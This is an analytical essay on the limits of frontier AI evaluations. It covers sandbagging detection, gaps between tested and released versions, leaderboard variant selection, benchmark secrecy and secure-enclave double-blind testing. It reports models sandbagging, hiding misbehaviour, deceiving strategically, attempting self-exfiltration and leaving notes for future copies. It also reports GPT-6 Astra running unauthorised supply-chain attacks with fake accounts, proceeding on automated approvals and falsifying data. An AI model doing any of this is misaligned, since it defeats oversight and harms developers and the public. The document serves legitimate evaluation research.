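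When told to sandbag, models can do badly on dangerous tasks while maintaining their scores on harmless ones, and can do it subtly enough to fool an automated monitor. D'Cruz and colleagues report that AISI induced this behaviour even in open-weight models several generations behind the frontier.

AISI tested two kinds of detector on models it had instructed to sandbag. The first reads the model's answers and written reasoning. The second, called a deception probe, is a classifier that looks for signs of sandbagging in the model's internal activity, so it needs white-box access. On small models, the probes worked well on both easy and hard tasks, but the text-based detector became less accurate as the tasks got harder. On a larger model with a more complicated task, both detectors were less accurate. One likely reason is that a genuine mistake looks much like a deliberate one, and models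 make more genuine mistakes on hard tasks. Sandbagging was also harder to detect when AISI had trained the model to imitate a weaker one than when it told the model to underperform.

The institute then used an automated monitor to search over 2,700 transcripts from its past tests for sandbagging that nobody had asked for. It found no case in which a model wrote that it intended to do badly. In a few cases, models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. This is mildly reassuring about the models of 2025, but the search could only find sandbagging that a model had discussed in its written reasoning. It would have missed a model that wrote down less of its reasoning or didn't mention its plan. AISI acknowledges that models may have sandbagged in ways it couldn't detect.

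By June 2026, METR was seeing this awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, which often reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI had given METR the model's raw reasoning and told it about internal incidents, including the model's attempts to hide misbehaviour.

Testers have no standard response to such signs. They can change the evidence the model sees and rerun the test, as Anthropic did when it investigated why Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. If the behaviour changes when the test looks more real, the first result depended partly on what the model believed about its situation. For suspected sandbagging, testers can fine-tune the model on correct solutions. A sudden large improvement after a few examples would suggest that the model already had the ability. Both checks require extra time and access, and a tester who has neither may only be able to report the doubt alongside the result, as Apollo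 did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

METR found some comfort in how openly Sol misbehaved. If OpenAI's monitoring and METR's tests could catch cheating and concealment, they would probably also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since training could have taught that model to avoid detection. The argument is sound as far as it goes, although it seems to make both good and bad behaviour grounds for concern. A clean record is good evidence only if the monitoring would have caught a problem, and METR says outsiders can't check that without deep access to the company's internal systems.

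### What a failure is worth

A genuine success shows that the model has the ability, at least under the conditions of the test. Once AISI had made sure that Mythos Preview hadn't cheated, a single success would have been enough to show that it could complete The Last Ones, even if it failed on later attempts.

A failure is much weaker evidence. If a model tries an attack ten times and fails every time, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate still runs from zero to about 31%. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, and an attacker who could try 22 times would have about a 90% chance of at least one success. These figures assume that the attacker has only the tester's prompts, tools and budget, but someone with months to prepare may have better prompts and tools and a larger budget. A short test with no successes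 is therefore mainly evidence that the ability isn't easy to bring out.

A model's failures are informative when the testers have tried hard enough to get it to succeed. One way to judge this is to increase the token budget until the results stop improving. On HealthBench, all six models in McFadyen and colleagues' study levelled off within the usual budget, so a model that fails there probably won't do much better with ten times as many tokens. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more computing power no longer lets a model complete harder tasks.

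A developer can also leave a safety margin. Suppose it believes that a model would be dangerous if it could complete hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and that better elicitation could increase a measured horizon up to sixfold, as the larger budget did for AISI's recent model. It could then require stronger safeguards once the measured horizon reached about six and a half hours. A model below that threshold would probably be below the dangerous level even if the testers had missed much of its ability.

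This is a good reply, but it depends on knowing how large the underestimate might be. McFadyen and colleagues warn that the test protocol may cause a plateau, in which case scores could rise again with a better scaffold. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing power than older ones, so a margin based on last year's models may be too small for this year's. Neither a larger budget nor a reasonable margin would help much against a model that deliberately did badly.

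When a model is far below a dangerous level of capability, even a rough test can rule the danger out with some confidence. As models get closer to that level, testers need longer tasks, more attempts and better elicitation to reach the same confidence, so a week of testing becomes less adequate.

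## When the version tested is not the version released

Even a long test with many attempts evaluates only the checkpoint and settings the testers used, and the public may get something different. The developer may train the model further after the test, or sell it with stronger safeguards or less computing power. It may also have tested several variants and then released, or advertised, only the one that did best. This selection can make a score misleading even if nobody changes the model afterwards.

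### The o3 preview

In December 2024, OpenAI invited the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds reasoning tests, to help announce an unreleased model called o3. Each puzzle in the foundation's ARC-AGI-1 test gives a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, the preview version of o3 solved 75.7% of a set of unpublished puzzles within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit on computing costs. With 172 times as much computing power, it solved 87.5%.

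OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and confirmed that it wasn't the model the ARC Prize Foundation had tested. The foundation ran its test again on the released model and reported much lower scores in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

| Version | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, December 2024 | Within the $10,000 limit | 75.7% |
| o3 preview, December 2024 | 172 times the computing power | 87.5% |
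| Released o3, April 2025 | Low reasoning effort | 41% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Medium reasoning effort | 53% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | High reasoning effort | No valid score |

At medium effort, the released model answered 93 of the 100 puzzles, and the foundation counted the other seven as wrong. Even if it had solved all seven, its score would have been 60%.

At high effort, the released model answered 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. The puzzles it failed to answer tended to be harder, so this score isn't directly comparable to the preview's best score, though the two are close. It solved about 30 puzzles, so its score on the full set could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%, depending on how it would have done on the 63 it didn't answer. The foundation left this result off its leaderboard.

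Further training explains only part of the drop, and outsiders can't tell how much. The released o3 was a different model that could also process images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. OpenAI also said customers would get less computing power than the preview had used. The preview had been trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but OpenAI said it hadn't trained the released model directly on the dataset. The foundation publishes training puzzles for this purpose, so using them wasn't cheating, but it probably helped the preview.

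The version customers could buy in April was considerably worse at solving puzzles than the one reported in December, although it was still the strongest public model the foundation had tested. In a safety test, it would be more worrying if the released version were the stronger one. If testers examine a model that has little computing power and the developer later gives customers more, the test will have understated what customers can do with it.

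### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot for sabotage and deception. Apollo found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. The snapshot tried to write self-spreading programs, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, and that the snapshot wasn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way. But it deceived so often when deception was useful that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

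Anthropic included this advice in the system card it published with the model. It had seen similar behaviour in its own tests and attributed most of it to a fault in the early snapshot, which was too ready to follow harmful instructions in a system prompt. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and it never used a typical prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant. Some details of the tests were also obviously artificial, such as a company named "SocialMedia Co."

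These are good reasons not to treat Apollo's rates as predictions of how the model would behave in an ordinary office. But they don't explain why the snapshot behaved so much worse than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic itself called that increase "highly concerning".

Anthropic then made the model less deferential to harmful prompts and released it without results from Apollo's tests on the final version. It relied largely on its own automated audits, which included similar scenarios, and concluded that the final model behaved roughly like others already in use. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found it strange that Anthropic didn't hire Apollo again to test the final version. The same commenter thought the system card was good overall and considered companies that don't admit such risks far worse.

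Anthropic had identified a likely cause and worked on it, so it was probably right that the final model was better. But later training doesn't reliably remove every fault found in a snapshot. Anthropic also found that once Opus 4 believed it had begun to copy itself out of the company's servers, it would usually continue. Ordinary training had done little to discourage this, and Anthropic added specific countermeasures so late that the behaviour was still largely present in the final model. Apollo had objected to how often the snapshot deceived, and only repeating the same tests could have shown how far that rate had fallen.

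Anthropic later checked more than one stage of training. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* reports that the company looked for sandbagging in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests. The transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots, the final version, and a "helpful-only" version without the usual training to refuse. Including all four makes it less likely that a problem at one stage will go unnoticed. But a single rate for the whole sample wouldn't describe the final version, because clean transcripts from three of the versions could hide a fault in the fourth.

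### GPT-6 Astra with the classifiers off

Even if the developer doesn't change the weights after a test, customers may use the model with different safeguards from the ones tested. Before GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026, UK AISI tested it with its cyber classifiers, the filters against harmful hacking, switched off.

AISI based the test on real cases in which models had attacked open-source software. It gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Nothing was connected to a real network, and another language model made up a plausible response whenever Astra used a tool. AISI then checked whether Astra attacked targets that weren't part of the exercise.

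According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack in this test, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. Astra invented people to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. OpenAI reports in its system card that Astra often asked for permission before it acted, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply. In some of those cases, Astra had recognised in its reasoning that the reply was automated.

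The system card gives a lower rate for the behaviour, 12% (60 of 499 runs). Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference from 29.2%, because the 95% confidence interval for that many independent runs is only about 9% to 15%. Neither percentage is a fixed property of Astra. AISI was still doing follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, so the later figure may come from different scenarios or a different way of counting.

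The wording of the task had an even larger effect. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was out of bounds, Astra did this in only 2 of 500 runs.

The public version of Astra comes with the classifiers that AISI had switched off, and OpenAI monitors the model for misbehaviour whenever customers let it use tools. The 29.2% rate in AISI's test therefore doesn't show how often customers' hacking tasks would end in a supply-chain attack. Most customers won't give Astra an apparently impossible hacking task, and AISI didn't measure how many attacks the standard safeguards would have stopped. Astra may also have attacked more readily because it suspected it was in a simulation. AISI considers this the main limitation of the test, but thinks it possible that the model would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

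The result suggests that the public version depends on safeguards outside the model to prevent this behaviour. Training had not removed the tendency, so it could reappear wherever those safeguards are missing or fail. This matters for OpenAI's own staff and for any partner who gets a less restricted version. OpenAI also has reason to test whether the classifiers, which were designed to block harmful requests from users, work equally well when the model starts an attack without being asked.

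How useful an ability test is for judging the public version also depends on how hard the safeguards are to get around. AISI's hacking results for GPT-5.5 came from a version without the public version's safeguards. Digital Today reports that testers found a way around those safeguards in about six hours, then got harmful answers to every malicious prompt they had prepared. For an attacker who knew that method, AISI's results would have been a better guide to what GPT-5.5 could do than its behavior for ordinary customers.

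AISI published a similar test of GPT-6.2 Astra in December 2026, two weeks after the model went on sale. The model broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness, in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the network. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* (in Turkish). The released version had stricter safeguards against risky hacking help, and customers had to pass an extra security review to get broader access.

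This reply is about access to the ability, not whether the model has it. But the test conditions also made the break-in easier. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), one of Windows' protections was off for technical reasons, a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and no security team was there to respond. A criminal who got around the safeguards might therefore do worse against a well-defended company than the models did in the test.

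A model may not have a single public version to compare with the one tested. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. Two customers can therefore get different answers from the same weights, and a tester with an ordinary account would see only one kind of behaviour.

### The best of 27 variants

Developers also test unreleased models on the public, usually without saying whose they are. The best-known site for this is Chatbot Arena, where a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that takes into account how strong each opponent was. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is:

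P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

Here A and B are the two models' scores. A model with a 17-point lead wins about 52% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64%.

Anonymous voting prevents people from favouring a famous company, and it gives developers a realistic sample of what people ask. The danger is that a developer can enter many variants while the public sees only the winner's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which uses data collected from the site between January and March 2025, reports 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. Another 16 on the site's separate image leaderboard bring Meta's total to 43. Google had 10 private variants on the main leaderboard, the start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none.

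The site didn't require developers to reveal these variants or publish all their scores. It also didn't guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome. They disclosed this, and tested their suspicion by entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

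Luck easily explains the 17-point gap. The site gave each score a margin of about 21 points either way. If that is a 95% interval, as is usual, the standard deviation of the error is about 11 points. The scores of two identical models would then differ by 17 points or more over a quarter of the time. A developer who published only the higher score would gain a few places without improving the model.

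The gain from luck increases with the number of variants. Suppose that N variants are equally good, and that each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The best score is then too high, on average, by:

s × ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Φ(x) is the probability that one error is smaller than x standard deviations, and φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at that point. For the largest error to be at x, one of the N errors must be there and the other N − 1 must be smaller, which gives the factors N and Φ(x)^(N−1). The integral adds up all possible values of x, each weighted by how likely it is to be the largest error.

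| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score | In points, if s is 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56s | 6 |
| 3 | 0.85s | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54s | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00s | 22 |

The first few variants add the most. Going from one variant to ten adds 17 points on average, while going from ten to 27 adds only about five more. Quadrupling the number of votes halves s and therefore the excess.

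The best defence of private testing is that real variants are seldom equally good. If a developer has 27 candidates and releases the one people like most, users get a better product. Suppose the true quality of the variants also varies with a standard deviation of 11 points. The highest-scoring of the 27 will then score about 31 points above the average variant. About half of that lead will be real, and the rest will be luck that would tend to disappear if the site measured the winner again with new votes.

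Singh and colleagues simulated variants that differed in quality, but they report the result inconsistently. In one passage they write that testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. Luck alone could produce gains that large only if scores were at least twice as noisy as Cohere's real ones, so much of the simulated gain presumably comes from choosing variants that really were better. This makes selection less misleading than it appears from the headline numbers, though it still favours developers who can enter more variants.

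Private testing also gives developers more of the site's prompts, which they can use for training. Cohere received 5.9% of the test prompts when it tested one variant and 19.4% when it tested three. In an experiment, the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. A variant may therefore win on the site without being better in general.

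The researchers wanted the site to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing, for example to three variants per developer at a time. With three equally good variants, the best score would still be too high by 0.85s on average, so a limit would reduce the problem but not remove it. Publishing every score would let readers correct for luck, but it would also reveal some of what a company is working on. Collecting new votes on the released version avoids that disclosure.

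The same bias can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a developer has ten candidates that all misbehave in 12% of runs, and tests each of them 100 times. On average, the candidate with the best result will misbehave in only about 7% of its test runs. If the developer releases that candidate and reports the 7%, it will have reported the test result accurately but understated how often the model misbehaves.

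### Retesting the released version

The most direct remedy is to repeat the important tests on the version customers will get, with the same safeguards. SecureBio did something close to this with GPT-6.2 Astra. The first variant had proved too willing to help people evade biosecurity screening, and OpenAI then sent SecureBio an updated one.

A retest can be much smaller than the original test if it looks for a particular fault. If 300 independent runs of the final version never show the fault, the tester can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about 1% of such runs. With 30 clean runs, the limit is about 10%. After Apollo's warning about Opus 4, even a few hundred runs of the final version would have been much better evidence than Anthropic's belief that the behaviour had improved.

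The retest also needs some new situations. If the developer trained the model on the same prompts that revealed the fault, the model may have learned to handle those prompts and little else. OpenAI takes this precaution when it tests jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse. Half of the prompts in its fixed sets came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data.

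Testing the final version can leave testers very little time. OpenAI gave Apollo a "near-final, representative version" of GPT-6 Astra, but the whole test lasted three days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. In 41% to 51% of samples, depending on its reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that because of this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

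The sensible compromise is to do the slow work on an early checkpoint and run the most informative tests on the final one. The developer has to leave time for that second round, because testers can't repeat anything if they receive the final version the evening before launch.

If nobody repeats the tests, the report should at least state exactly what the testers examined. AISI did part of this in November 2025, when it described one of the models in an alignment study as "a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5". Readers then know the released model may differ, but not by how much. OpenAI's description of Astra as "representative" is less useful because it leaves out who compared the versions and what they compared. Some government reports use a codename, which helps only readers who can find out which model it refers to.

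A fuller description would give the checkpoint's date, the kind of training that followed, which safeguards were on, and how much computing power the model could use. This would help readers compare results such as those for the two Mythos Preview checkpoints that AISI tested. Later corrections would also help, as when ARC Prize added a note to its December article to say that the released o3 was a different model.

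Developers also need a rule for when a change is large enough to require another test. The amount of additional training is easy to measure but an imperfect guide, because a small amount aimed at one behavior can change that behavior a great deal. A better rule would be to run a short, fixed set of tests on each new version and repeat the full evaluation if any result changes by more than an agreed amount. OpenAI now does something similar internally, requiring a model to pass alignment tests before staff can use it widely.

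Each new version should be compared with the last one that testers fully examined. If the developer compares it only with the version just before it, many small changes can add up without requiring a new test. This also applies after launch, because companies continue to update models under the same name. OpenAI warns in its system card that the figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first launched.

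The rule should cover system prompts and filters as well as training. AISI reduced Astra's rate of unauthorised attacks from 12% to 0.4% by changing the instructions. A developer who later removed a similar instruction from its product could undo the improvement without retraining the model.

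## Keeping the model and the test questions secret

Retesting a model with new questions is useful only if the developer hasn't seen them. But when an evaluator sends a prompt to a checkpoint on the developer's servers, the developer can read it. The evaluator could run the model on its own machines instead, but the developer would then have to hand over the weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no developer that has given outsiders an unprotected copy of frontier weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

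### What each side could lose

| Secret | Who protects it | Harm if it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Anyone with a copy can run the model without its filters, and the developer can't recall it |
| Design and training data | Developer | Competitors can copy expensive work |
| Abilities and launch date | Developer | Rivals can time their own launches, and investors can trade on the news |
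| Ways around the safeguards | Both | Attackers can use them until the developer closes the gap |
| Test questions and answers | Evaluator | Developers may train later models on them, so high scores mean little |
| Classified knowledge | Evaluator, usually a government | Someone building a weapon learns something they were missing |

A classified question can reveal sensitive information even without its answer. If an official asks a model about a particular step in making a weapon, anyone who sees the prompt can guess that the step matters.

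Test questions can also leak without any intention to cheat. A developer may store prompts to find faults in its service, and a different team may later train a model on them. In 2024, Xu and colleagues found strong evidence of benchmark leakage in roughly half of the 31 models they examined, and in 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues found that contamination inflates scores more in larger models (both cited by Trask and colleagues).

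Either the developer has always had to risk exposing the model or the evaluator has had to risk exposing the test questions, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined is a non-profit that makes software for working with data its users can't see. Evaluators usually take the risk, which is understandable because they can write new questions, whereas a developer can't make stolen weights secret again. But new questions are expensive. FedScoop reports that experts had to write the 600 chemistry questions in Scale AI's DualChem, and evaluators with doctorate-level knowledge had to review them.

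Keeping questions secret also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are clear and whether the official answers are right. Truong, Wang and colleagues describe this as a choice between protecting a benchmark's integrity and letting people see why they should trust it. An evaluator can reduce the problem by publishing a few sample questions and letting an independent expert read the rest.

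### Contracts, reviews and locked rooms

Most evaluators and developers rely on contracts to protect secrets. A non-disclosure agreement forbids evaluators from revealing what they learn, and often comes with rules of engagement that define what they may do with the model. These contracts are rarely public, so outsiders know their terms mainly from evaluators' reports.

In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR described some of the terms it worked under, including a standard non-disclosure agreement. Because OpenAI had also shared sensitive information, the company's communications and legal staff "required review and approval" of the report. METR said this requirement didn't apply to the other reports on its website.

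Companies have a legitimate reason to review an evaluator's report before publication. The evaluator may not realise that a harmless-looking number reveals a model's size, or that an example shows attackers how to get past a filter. But a company that can remove secrets can usually also ask the evaluator to soften criticism, and readers can't tell which it did. Brundage and colleagues list softened or withheld negative findings among the things outsiders can't detect from public information.

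The terms can vary between evaluators working with the same company. Anthropic has to approve what SecureBio publishes but generally not what METR publishes. A reasonable contract would list the kinds of information the developer may remove and let the evaluator say when something has been removed. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board, and sometimes to regulators, even if the public gets a shorter version.

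Developers also limit how many people learn a secret. Charnock and colleagues recommend "least privilege", which means giving each evaluator only the information their task needs. They also list document rooms on the company's premises, background checks and a ban on wireless connections for outside devices.

If some material is too sensitive even for a document room, Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system analyse or summarise it for the auditors. The auditors would then depend on the summary, which could leave out something important. The team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in found that its own AI agents' analysis was often wrong or overconfident, so AI systems seem better suited to finding documents for auditors than to summarising documents the auditors can't read.

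To protect the questions, a developer can promise not to store the evaluator's prompts (zero logging). Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that such promises, together with contracts, have long kept outside prompts confidential at Google. This may well be true, but an evaluator can't see whether logging is off, and a well-meaning company can make a mistake.

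Evaluators keep some test questions secret. Developers can't train on a held-out test, and a reserve set is stricter because no model has ever processed its questions. Each reserve question can be used only once, because after the evaluator sends it to a developer's server, it stays secret only if the developer keeps its promise not to disclose or use it.

Classified test questions need more protection than a promise to keep them secret, so CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments. Executive Order 14409 adds its own confidentiality conditions.

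### The FrontierMath dispute

Secrecy can also damage trust in a test when it hides who has access to the questions. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original, unpublished maths problems. The best models then available solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its unreleased o3 model had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch updated its FrontierMath paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

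OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them, with their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this. In January 2025, Epoch said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. It admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

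Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its agreement not to train on the test questions. But a developer can keep such an agreement and still benefit from having the questions. It can run several checkpoints on them and choose the best, or adjust its prompts and scaffold until the score rises.

Epoch's remedy was a held-out set of about 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Epoch was still preparing this set when the dispute began, so it couldn't yet verify the 25% score OpenAI had reported. Epoch later tested the released o3 and measured about 10%. The released o3 was a different model with less computing power, and Epoch used a newer version of the problem set, so the lower score isn't evidence of cheating.

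A better check is to compare one model's scores on the shared and held-out problems. Suppose a model solves 60 of 250 shared problems (24%) and 7 of 50 held-out ones (14%). If the two sets are equally hard, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than one time in ten. With 50 held-out problems, Epoch could detect a model that had memorised many solutions, but it might miss a modest advantage. A developer that has the questions could also pay mathematicians to solve them.

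Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose such arrangements publicly. This policy is sensible because the secrecy clause in Epoch's contract had concealed only that the company being tested had paid for the test. It had not protected the model or the problems.

### A sealed computer for both secrets

A secure enclave is meant to prevent leaks, rather than punish them as a contract can. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer. The computer's chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the company that owns the computer can't read it. If one side puts in the model and the other puts in the test questions, the enclave can run the test and release only what both have agreed on.

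They first have to know what software is running inside the enclave. The enclave proves this by attestation, which depends on hashes. A hash is a short number calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different number. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign the hashes of the software it has loaded. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

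Trask and colleagues describe how a developer and an evaluator can use this for a "double-blind" test:

1. One side rents the computer and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but gets no other privilege.
2. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software, from the firmware up to the program that manages the test. It also creates a temporary encryption key.
3. Each side sends a fresh random number and receives a signed report containing that number, the hashes and the public half of the temporary key. The random number shows that nobody has reused an old report.
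4. Each side compares the hashes with those of the software it has agreed to trust. Ideally the software is open source, and anyone can rebuild it and get the same hashes.
5. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and scoring code. The enclave's temporary key protects both uploads on the way in.
6. Both sides review and approve the code. The enclave then runs the test, sends the agreed output to the agreed recipient, and shuts down.

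The sixth step is difficult because the code itself can be secret. A developer may not want to show how its model works, but the evaluator needs to know that the hidden code won't copy the prompts and send them out. The proposed solution lets the developer black out parts of its code while the enclave checks that those parts use only basic operations from an approved list. The list includes adding two tables of numbers, for instance, but not opening a network connection. The evaluator can hide parts of its scoring method in the same way.

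### Three pilots

In 2024, OpenMined tried an early version of this with staff from Anthropic and the British institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the partners used GPT-2, an old open model, in place of an Anthropic model, and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of a confidential test. Even with everyone on the same call, preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the data and running the model took only 1 minute and 11 seconds.

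*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, University of Cambridge, 2025) describes a prototype that also shows the public which model the auditors tested. An enclave hashes the weights, the audit code and the questions, signs a statement linking all three to the score, and publishes the statement in a permanent log. A second enclave can later run the model for customers, after checking that its weights have the same hash.

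The prototype ran on ordinary processors because the Amazon enclaves it used couldn't include a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs large models. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU, and cost about 48 times as much ($5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12). The paper's introduction gives the figure as 21.7 times, but that matches the comparison between a GPU and an ordinary processor without an enclave. The researchers expect a version with suitable GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as normal.

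The first test in which both sides had real secrets to protect took place in 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model. AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, tested it on reserve questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test, using its own private prompts to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

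| | 2024 pilot | 2025 prototype | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, as a stand-in | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to fit | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Test | 5 rows of a biology dataset | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Unpublished prompts from MLCommons and Singapore |
| Hardware | NVIDIA H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud | Ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud | One NVIDIA H100 GPU in Google's cloud |
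| Cost | 28 minutes, mostly for agreement | About 48 times GPU inference | Under 5% extra computing, by NVIDIA's estimate |
| Main limit | Neither side risked a real secret | Small model, very slow | Evaluators couldn't inspect all of Google's code |

The 2026 pilot is an advance because both sides trusted the system with something they wanted to keep secret. But it was mostly a test of the system itself, and the technical report gives no scores for the model. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was already on sale and fits on a single GPU. The largest models need many GPUs, and the earlier pilot's researchers warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal something about a model's design.

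Computing cost no longer seems to be the main obstacle. In both of OpenMined's pilots, legal work, engineering and review took more time than the computing in the enclave. Standard contracts and software could reduce that time, which is presumably one reason NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners.

### Proving a result with mathematics

Cryptographic proofs avoid the need to trust a chip. The developer runs the model in the usual way and then produces a proof that the answer came from particular weights. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

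South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, showed how to do this for many kinds of model. The developer has secret weights W, receives an input x, and calculates the output y = f(x, W), where f is the structure of the model. It then publishes:

(x, y, H(W), π)

H(W) is the hash of the weights and π is the proof. To produce π, the software turns the model's calculation into a long list of equations, each covering one small operation. The proof shows that the developer knows some set of weights that has this hash and satisfies every equation. A "zero-knowledge" proof reveals nothing more about the weights, although this system does reveal the general type of model.

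If the developer does this for every question in a benchmark, readers can check the total score. They can also check that H(W) stayed the same throughout, so the developer can't use different weights for different questions.

The first proofs for language models were extremely slow. South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds (about 46 minutes) to prove one step of a tiny model with 250,000 parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). A language model runs one such step for each token it writes. Checking the proof took less than three seconds, so the developer, who produces the proof, does nearly all of the computation.

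Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter and token for a model with about 32 billion parameters, or roughly 15 to 24 milliseconds per token. An earlier system, zkLLM, needed 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter and token on a different model, but part of the improvement comes from a better GPU. AISI's simulated network attack can use 100 million tokens in one attempt, so proving a single attempt would take one GPU about 18 to 28 days at Sable's rate and about three years at zkLLM's.

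A developer could divide the work among many GPUs, but frontier models are larger, and long tasks take more computation per token. Sable doesn't yet hide the weights, which a developer would want to keep secret before releasing a model. Another system, FlashProve, hides them with a similar amount of computation, but only for text of up to 1,024 tokens. Some published speeds are projections. *NanoZK* (2026), for example, measured small parts of a model and extrapolated to one the size of GPT-2.

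These proofs don't protect the evaluator's questions either, because the developer has to see x to run the model on it. If the developer publishes H(W) before receiving the questions, though, the proofs can stop it from training the model on them and then claiming that the trained version was the one tested. The questions would still no longer be secret when the next model is tested. An enclave is more promising for tests where both the model and the questions must stay secret.

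### Who still has to be trusted

In Google's announcement, Isaac and colleagues write that the 2026 pilot's system can "cryptographically verify" that the evaluation data and the model both stay private. Trask and colleagues are more careful in the technical report, describing an enclave as close to a system that needs no trust, because the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to work together to break it.

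That is good protection when the cloud company is neutral, but in this pilot Google owned both the model and the cloud, and its services signed and checked the attestation report. Google's engineers had also found it too difficult to run Gemini using only open-source components, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all the code that handled their prompts. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild part of the operating system to confirm its hashes. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

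Nothing suggests that Google abused this position, but AVERI had to trust the company more than the phrase "double-blind" implies. The 2024 pilot required less trust because neither the developer nor the evaluator owned the cloud. A future test could also use a neutral cloud if the developer were willing to send its weights there.

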